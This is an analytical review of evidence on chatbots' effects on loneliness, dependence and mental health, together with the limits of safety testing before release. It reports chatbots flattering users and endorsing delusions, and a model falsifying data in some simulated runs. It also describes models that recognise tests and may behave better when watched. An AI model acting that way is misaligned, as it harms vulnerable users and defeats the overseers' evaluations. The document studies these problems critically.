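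In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Peart and colleagues cite the trial for its finding that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

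The features that the researchers randomised made little difference. For a given amount of daily use, people assigned either voice finished slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people assigned text. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could choose their topics. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.02 to 0.04 in size, which is tiny whether they are points on the 1-to-4 scale or standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Adjusting for daily use also weakens the comparison, because the expressive voice led people to talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every participant had a chatbot, so the season or taking part in a study could explain the fall.

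*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. The researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that goes with humour, simulated emotion and claims of life experience. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

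After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People with a warm version were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to the early stages of dependence, in which someone keeps wanting something but enjoys it less. That comparison may be too strong, because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Because the appeal fades, a company that tests a new personality for a few days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, will probably overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

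Flattery from chatbots seems to affect how people feel about their friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times in three weeks. People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those given the neutral version. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask people close to them.

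People with the sycophantic chatbot were on average 0.2 standard deviations less satisfied. A randomly chosen member of that group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The groups did not differ detectably in mood, time spent with others or how well they felt other people understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so flattery was more likely to do harm than in an ordinary week. They found no stronger effects among people with weak social networks, which counts against the idea that only isolated users are at risk.

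A single conversation can change how someone sees a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions far more often than people did. Peart and colleagues give the difference as 49%, while the 2025 preprint gives 50% overall and 47% for general requests for advice. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, which typically made up more than two thirds of replies to general requests for advice.

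Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid chatbot. Compared with those who used the candid chatbot, people who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. These effects are larger than those in the month-long trials, but the researchers measured them minutes after the conversation and did not check who later apologised.

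### Two weeks without AI

Comparing one chatbot with another cannot show whether people would be better off without chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having people stop using AI. Between May and July 2026, the researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses.

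The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Neither their emotional state nor the time they spent working changed detectably. An average of 0.10 could mean that everyone became very slightly less lonely, or that one person in 20 improved by two standard deviations and nobody else changed. Which of these happened would matter a good deal to a regulator.

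The result is fragile. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found. The probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 2.8%, but the researchers had two main predictions, and a simple correction for testing both would double that probability to 5.6%, above the usual 5% limit. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Correcting for the dropouts gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better.

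If the effect is real, companionship had little to do with it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave up AI said they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead, and others said they spent less time on a device. A law on companion chatbots would not address either effect. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend abstaining from AI, because it has benefits that their study did not measure.

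### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies, built by researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States. They gave it to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations further in the Therabot group, depending on the condition. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about harm, cites the trial as a sign of what such chatbots could do.

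The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and may put off seeking other help because treatment is coming. The trial therefore does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or even a good self-help book. But the comparison is fair for people who cannot get a therapist and would realistically get no help otherwise. The Dartmouth team also monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for people who confide in ChatGPT.

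Other trials have found smaller benefits. In a 2017 trial, 70 students used either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks, and depression scores fell further with Woebot. The e-book made this a harder comparison, but the trial was small and Woebot's founder helped to run it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, and slightly faster among students with the app. The standardised effects were 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for sense of belonging. These students were not patients, so they had less room to improve, and the analysis rightly counted everyone who received the app, including those who hardly opened it.

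Ordinary assistants have not produced benefits like Therabot's. The UK AI Security Institute's Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve. Companion chatbots eased loneliness in experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, which measured it before and after short conversations for up to a week. This result is compatible with the longer trials, since a chat can make someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

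| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Who paid or took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other forms of ChatGPT | Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | 4 weeks | Colder versions, or one conversation | Most authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Neutral or challenging versions, or no AI | UK AI Security Institute, research councils and foundations |
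| Cheng and colleagues | 800 | One conversation | A more candid version | Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | OpenAI helped pay participants; Stanford and a US science agency also contributed |
| Therabot | 210 | 4 weeks | A waiting list | The team that built the chatbot |

OpenAI's involvement has not obviously produced results that favour the company. It helped pay the participants in a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's main product may make people slightly lonelier. The Therabot team had more reason to hope for a good result because it was testing its own product, so an independent trial would be more useful than another by Therabot's makers.

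### Rare harm and children

None of the trials in the table studied children, although most of the new laws were written for them. A 14-year-old may react quite differently from a 40-year-old, for better or worse.

The trials were also far too small to detect rare harm. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 0.6% of adults reported a suicide attempt in 2023. Suppose chatbots raised that rate by a fifth, to 0.72%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the increase would need to follow about 71,000 people with a chatbot and 71,000 without one for a year. The largest trial so far had 3,534 participants and lasted a month. Deaths are rarer still, so a trial to detect an increase in them would need to be many times larger.

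The small average effects therefore offer little reassurance about the worst cases, such as a harm that befell one user in 50,000.

### Companion users a year later

Observational studies can follow people for longer than experiments can, and can include people whom an ethics committee would not let researchers put at risk. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with them about a year later. People who kept up a companionship with a chatbot had lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people.

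Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. If users who were doing well were less likely to answer, those who did would look worse than the whole group. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it depends on assumptions about why people drop out. As in Gallup's survey of young people, it is also unclear whether AI use or poor wellbeing came first. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

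### Chat logs and clinical cases

Moore and colleagues studied severe cases using the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and a language model labelled each one for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion or the chatbot claimed to be conscious. The researchers checked 560 of these labels by hand and agreed with 78% of them.

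In these logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot then encouraged them, 33% and 17%. The 17% figure may be an error, as it nearly matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

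All 19 logs contain delusions because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that did not, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are. It also has no ordinary logs for comparison. The paper classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but its criteria included summarising what the user had just said, which assistants do routinely. Conversations lasted about twice as long after a declaration of romantic interest, but a user who is already absorbed may be more likely to make one. The researchers call their findings correlations and ask for longitudinal studies. Their funders included the National Science Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI.

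The logs show that chatbots have repeatedly endorsed the delusions of people who were losing touch with reality. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about such experiences for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Moore, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues report that the interviews support the findings from the logs. Neither kind of evidence can show whether the delusions would have developed, or passed, without the chatbot.

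Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group whose founder told Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* that the group had received 350 cases. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, most of them young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful.

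The notes have one advantage over the support group, because patients could appear in them without blaming a chatbot or volunteering. But the notes mention chatbot use only if the doctor asked about it or the patient brought it up, and someone then wrote it down. Doctors would therefore probably suspect a chatbot in more than 38 patients if they knew about the chatbot use, though chatbots may have made fewer than 38 patients ill.

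### What users say about themselves

The survey for Mental Health UK is useful because the same people were asked about both good and bad effects. Peart and colleagues report the answers of the about 740 respondents, out of 2,000, who had used a chatbot for their mental health.

| What users reported | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| They found it beneficial | 66% | 490 |
| It helped them avoid a possible crisis | 20% | 150 |
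| It gave them harmful information about suicide | 11% | 80 |
| It triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide | 9% | 70 |

These answers don't establish that chatbots prevent two crises for each one they cause. The same person may have reported both, since someone can find a chatbot helpful for months and then have one terrible night with it. A "possible crisis" also covers anything from a panic attack to a suicide attempt. And people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. Someone who felt desperate at midnight and better by morning may credit the chatbot when sleep would have helped as much. People may also blame a chatbot for suicidal thoughts that returned during a conversation but were already coming back.

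The survey could not include people who had died, and people in crisis rarely fill in questionnaires, so it probably misses the worst outcomes. Even so, the 9% figure suggests that harm extends well beyond the few cases reported in the press, and the 66% figure suggests that these conversations also help people. None of the large trials was run among people who already use chatbots for support, and both figures are a reason to run one.

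### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's weekly estimates, published in October 2025, cover far more people than any study. The table adds the company's figure for emotional attachment and again assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
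| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Au Yeung and colleagues also read these as shares of users, and OpenAI published separate, smaller shares for messages, so Fraser and colleagues seem to have misread the figures. We can't tell from the weekly numbers how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week.

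OpenAI produced the figures itself, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that no outsider has validated them. Because the signs are rare, many of the people flagged may be false alarms, such as novelists, worried friends and students writing essays.

Since the figures measure distress among users and not harm done by ChatGPT, interpreting them requires a base rate, and a rough calculation shows how hard that is to pin down. In the same American survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them was in that state for an average of *w* weeks, the share in any one week would be

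1.4% × *w* ÷ 52.

If *w* is two weeks, this comes to 0.05%, and ChatGPT's users would look three times as troubled as the public. They would look the same if *w* is between five and six weeks, which gives 0.15%. Nobody knows *w* that precisely. Many people also never tell a chatbot about such plans, and ChatGPT's users are younger than the public and live all over the world. The figure is compatible with ChatGPT making things worse, making them better or having no effect.

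A proper comparison group would be non-users of the same age, country and state of mind as the users, and researchers would have to measure both groups in the same way. OpenAI's software cannot measure non-users because it analyses chatbot conversations, so researchers would need health records or repeated surveys instead. They could pay a large random sample of users to stop using the chatbot, as Zhao and colleagues did on a small scale, though it might be unethical to take it away from someone who depends on it in a crisis.

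Researchers could also look for places where access to these systems changed for reasons unrelated to mental health. For example, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Too few Italians relied on it for support then for the block to be a good test, but an outage or a ban today might be one.

### Is "AI psychosis" a distinct condition?

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers began writing about "AI psychosis" in 2025, but it is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disordered thinking as well as delusions, but the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer the term "AI delusions". Au Yeung and colleagues write "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open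 whether the chatbot was the cause.

Au Yeung and colleagues give several reasons to treat delusions involving chatbots as a condition of their own. People have had delusions about machines such as radios for at least a century, but a chatbot can reply, adding details to a delusion and supplying arguments for it. Patients also tend to turn to the chatbot for company, whereas many people with schizophrenia lose interest in company altogether. Naming the condition would help doctors recognise cases and researchers count them consistently. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that awareness of problem gaming grew when psychiatrists listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study.

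They also give the arguments against an official label. The evidence consists largely of press stories and single case reports, and a label could make a loose collection of cases look like one illness. Doctors can already use existing diagnoses to record that something set off or prolonged a psychosis, as with cannabis or lack of sleep. The name implies a cause that nobody has proved, may stigmatise people who use chatbots, and could distract from more common problems such as dependence or worsening eating disorders.

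Much of the disagreement is about whether the heavy chatbot use or the mental illness came first. People who are becoming manic sleep little, talk a great deal and have grand ideas, so they would probably spend whole nights with a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. The Human Line Project says that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness, which suggests that chatbots can affect people who were previously well, although anyone having a first psychotic episode has no earlier history of psychosis.

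Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis after chatbot use. In most studies, about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 800 million people, that is about 216,000 a year, many of whom will have talked to ChatGPT beforehand. A few hundred reports therefore do not prove an effect. Coincidence does not explain why the chatbots in the logs agreed that users had supernatural powers or had discovered faster-than-light travel, but this agreement does not show that the chatbots caused the delusions.

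Researchers could separate the two by dating the first sign of a delusion in the logs and comparing it with relatives' accounts and medical records of the weeks before. They could also test whether patients recover faster when they stop using the chatbot. Countries with national health registers could check whether first episodes have become more common since 2023. But if chatbots caused 10,000 extra cases a year worldwide, the rate among users would rise by less than 5%, and normal year-to-year variation could easily hide that in a single country's register.

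## Can tests before release show how a system will behave?

Harm from chatbots may take years to show up in health statistics, if it ever does, so companies and regulators judge new models mainly by how they reply in tests. The scores have improved quickly. OpenAI reported that compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in seven weeks of 2025. Anthropic reported that the share of appropriate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 56% to 86% between two Claude models.

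To produce such a score, testers collect a set of conversations, have the model write a reply in each, and count the replies that a grader accepts. The score therefore depends on the conversations and the grader as well as the model.

### OpenAI's 93%

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5, from 15 August and 3 October. The test has more than 1,000 conversations, and a language model grades the replies against OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

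Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of conversations, at random and independently. A tester who keeps only the conversations in which the old model failed will score the old model at 0% and the new one at 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI's test probably has a milder form of this problem, since the August version passed some of the cases.

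OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports two other measurements of the same change. The table shows all three as reductions in replies that broke the rules or that graders considered undesirable.

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on hard conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 90% |
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% |
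| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | GPT-4o | 39% |

The model probably did improve, but the clinicians found the smallest improvement. The different baseline does not seem to explain this. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so a comparison with GPT-4o should have shown a larger fall. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations or judged more strictly than the software.

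OpenAI also used the same written guides both to train the model and to track its performance. The 93% figure therefore measures how well GPT-5 learned OpenAI's rules, not whether those rules are right or whether users were any better off.

### Anthropic's scores

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from several tests of the same models, which it ran without the system prompt that Claude normally receives.

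| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message that clearly signals risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations about mental health struggles, taken over midway from an older Claude | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Real conversations in which an older Claude may have flattered the user | Not given | 16.5% | 10% |

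A regulator who relied on single-message tests would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately three times as often as Opus 4.5.

The last row may be less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic did not select those conversations for bad replies and some may have needed little correction. In a separate test, one model acted out a scenario and another graded the result. The newer models had scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in that test. Anthropic thinks the low scores in the table reflect a trade-off between friendliness and pushback. Its smaller model Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, corrected course in 37% of cases, but testers sometimes found its objections excessive.

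Later models do not always do better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A company that uses one of these models in its own companion app writes its own system prompt, so it may not benefit from that fix. Testers therefore need to examine the finished product as well as the model.

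### The Oxford study

In November 2026, Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published an experiment that varied the timing of a user's disclosures but kept their content the same. They prepared nine scenarios with three support workers from a community mental health service in London, each with five to seven years' experience. The scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness.

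The researchers started with a scripted conversation in which the user asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or making a meal from pasta and an egg. For each scenario, they added five cues that together would worry a support worker. In the mildest depression scenario, the user apologises for being slow and mentions not sleeping well. In the most serious one, the user cannot sleep at all and feels "completely wired".

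In one version, all five cues appeared together at turn 21. In another, they appeared one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A control version had no cues. The researchers ran every version 30 or 100 times on each of six models, which produced more than 7,400 conversations.

They graded the reply at turn 21 on five levels, from weakest to strongest: ignoring the distress, offering only sympathy, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the level they expected in each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower level in the other three.

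| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues together | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

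GPT-5.5 suggested support 71% of the time even when the cues were spread out, but it met the support workers' expectations only 3% of the time, because they expected something stronger in eight of the nine scenarios. Someone who thinks a gentle suggestion is enough would judge the same replies much less harshly. The drop between the two versions is harder to dispute, because it appears in all six models on both measures, and the support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the cues were spread out.

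The experiment also isolates the effect of timing better than earlier work did. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a user's messages came in one prompt, and in 50% when they came over five turns. But the single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the gap. The Oxford researchers lightly edited the cues when combining them into one message, but they still found the effect in every model when they repeated the experiment with the exact original wording.

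The results apply more to the models than to products such as ChatGPT. The researchers used an interface for software developers, with no system prompt and with extended reasoning switched off. ChatGPT has further safeguards, so GPT-5.5 may do better there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI still calls recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

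Grading only the last reply may also have been unfair to a model that had suggested help at turn 16 and did not repeat the suggestion. The grader was another Claude model, and the two Claude models did best. One of the researchers scored 80 replies separately and agreed closely with the grader, which makes serious bias less likely.

The scripted user could not answer when a model asked how things were, and always wrote in English in the style of one young person. The scale measures the strength of a model's response but not its quality. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm, which this scale would not detect. The study did not test whether the more protective models would also interrupt someone who mentioned a single late night.

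The researchers cannot say why Claude did better. They point out that under Anthropic's guidelines Claude should protect the user's interests and volunteer useful information, whereas under OpenAI's Model Spec the assistant may not override what the user has asked for. They suggest running the same model with two system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other telling it to help only with the task. If the model responded better to scattered cues with the first prompt, companies would have a fairly cheap remedy.

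### EUDAIMONIA

A chatbot can respond well to distress and still encourage an unhealthy attachment. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *EUDAIMONIA*, using a "Social AI Design Code" they wrote with advice from psychologists and people who work on online safety. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and avoid prolonging conversations for its own sake. The test checks for nine faults, including flattery, claims to have feelings or a personal life, and failure to correct a user who seems to think the chatbot is a person.

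The researchers began with 3.2 million messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. They used a cheap model and then stronger ones to find opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break the code. This left 322 real messages, and they added 647 rewritten ones to cover more situations. Three models from 2024 and 2025 then answered all 969 messages. Whenever a model broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for that message, giving 3,147 checks.

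Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, failed around 60%. Most messages carry several checks, so even Grok 4.7 broke at least one requirement on 32% of messages. It also failed 53% of the checks on whether it disclosed that it was an AI.

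Companies can evidently improve on these measures, since Grok 3 failed 67% of the checks 19 months earlier. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, before Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so the companies could have trained these models on them. But the two models also had the lowest violation rates in conversations that the researchers kept private, which suggests that they had not simply learned the published messages.

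Extended reasoning, in which the model does more computation before answering, did not reduce failures. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of the checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it. The researchers tried this on only one model, so another company's model might respond differently.

The private set contains 229 conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. Grok 4.7 broke a requirement in 39% of these conversations, against 32% of the single messages, and every other model tested in both ways also did worse in the conversations. Part of the increase arises because a model that replies more times has more chances to break a requirement. For example, a model with a steady 10% chance of breaking a requirement in each reply has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three replies.

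These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already caused other models to fail. They also do not measure harm. Huang and colleagues say that a violation is behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and that informed adults may choose to override the code, for example by asking for roleplay. Their advisers included lawyers involved in lawsuits over chatbots, and people who enjoy a chatbot's compliments might write a different code.

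GPT-5.5 shows how much a model's results can depend on the choice of test. It had the lowest violation rate of the 22 models in the results Huang and colleagues published in May, but it met the Oxford standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered cues.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even a perfectly realistic test contains few conversations compared with a service used by hundreds of millions of people. If a model has a chance *p* of failing in each conversation, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves possible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

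(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The table applies it to a service that handles a million similar conversations.

| Test conversations, all without failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
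| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning had one such conversation, a test of 1,000 conversations that found no bad replies could not rule out as many as 3,600 bad replies a week. The true number might also be zero.

The rule also assumes that testers draw their conversations at random from real use. Running one script 100 times shows how reliably a model handles that script, but it shows little about how the model will respond to the next user, who will write something else. The Oxford study therefore counts as nine scenarios rather than thousands. Companies' collections of hard cases are not random samples either. They are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but nobody can use the scores to estimate how often a model will fail in public use.

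A small test can easily miss a real fault. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and that the model falsified data in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

Testers can get closer to real use by replaying old conversations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write it instead. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 1,000 tasks, OpenAI could have expected about one flag for each model, too few to tell them apart.

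A company could do the same with past conversations about loneliness or self-harm, although it would have to process extremely private material. The method also shows only the next reply. If the new model says something different, nobody knows how the user would have answered, so detectors would still be needed after release.

### Scoring long conversations

The Oxford conversations had 21 turns before the graded reply, but a real user may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot over several weeks. Testers cannot script a conversation that long, because each reply affects what the user says next.

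OpenAI has partly addressed this by having software play the user. It describes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a deliberately difficult user reacts to what the model writes. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. These tests cover more of what can go wrong than a fixed script does, if the simulated user behaves enough like a person in distress.

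The test measures the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of messages comply and failures occur independently, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. If failures cluster in certain conversations, fewer users will see one, but those who do will see several. A company should therefore publish the share of conversations that contain a failure as well as the share of messages that comply.

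### Psychiatrists who disagree

Someone also has to decide which replies are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models. After practising with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

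The researchers measured agreement between the psychiatrists with a coefficient that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between the raters or error. The coefficient ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities, and researchers usually consider values below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or thoughts of suicide and self-harm, and least about replies concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

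Interviews suggested that much of the disagreement was about principles. One psychiatrist first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third wanted the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how well they stated their limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 on that quality, the third nearly always gave it a 2. Averaging those two scores would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist would agree with.

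The coefficient makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. It falls when the replies are all of similar quality, because small differences of opinion then make up most of the variation. Scores differed from the mean by only about half a point on average. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how widely the profession disagrees.

But OpenAI reports similar disagreement among a larger group of clinicians, who agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time.

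The Oxford support workers agreed more often, but they worked for the same service and may have shared its habits, so another panel could have set a different standard. A regulator that sets a pass mark should have several panels grade the same replies and check whether a model that passes with one fails with another. It can also ask narrower questions, such as whether a reply names a crisis service, which clinicians can easily agree on even though they may never agree on how warm a reply should be.

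### Models that recognise a test

Some models write, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that they may be taking part in a test. If they behave better as a result, the test gives too favourable a picture. Anthropic said it left out the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often mentioned that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company suspected that it recognised them even when it did not mention it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

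The problem has grown since then. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 28% from GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well it was aligned with its developers' intentions.

These figures come from tests of deception and sabotage, which often use far-fetched scenarios, and the rate may be lower in conversations about wellbeing. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks, Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model mentioned a possible test, so openly recognising the test does not explain Astra's better score there.

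Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated security exercises, and that its reasoning often mentioned that the exercise might be simulated. The institute could not tell whether the model would have attacked if it had believed the targets were real.

A model may easily recognise a test of wellbeing when the user lists several textbook symptoms in one message. This might account for part of the gap in the Oxford study, since a question about pasta with a remark about sleep looks less like a test. The models in that study ran without written reasoning, which might have shown whether they suspected a test. Using messages from real people, as Huang and colleagues did, should reduce the problem, but a company cannot be sure that doing so removes it.

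### Looking inside the model

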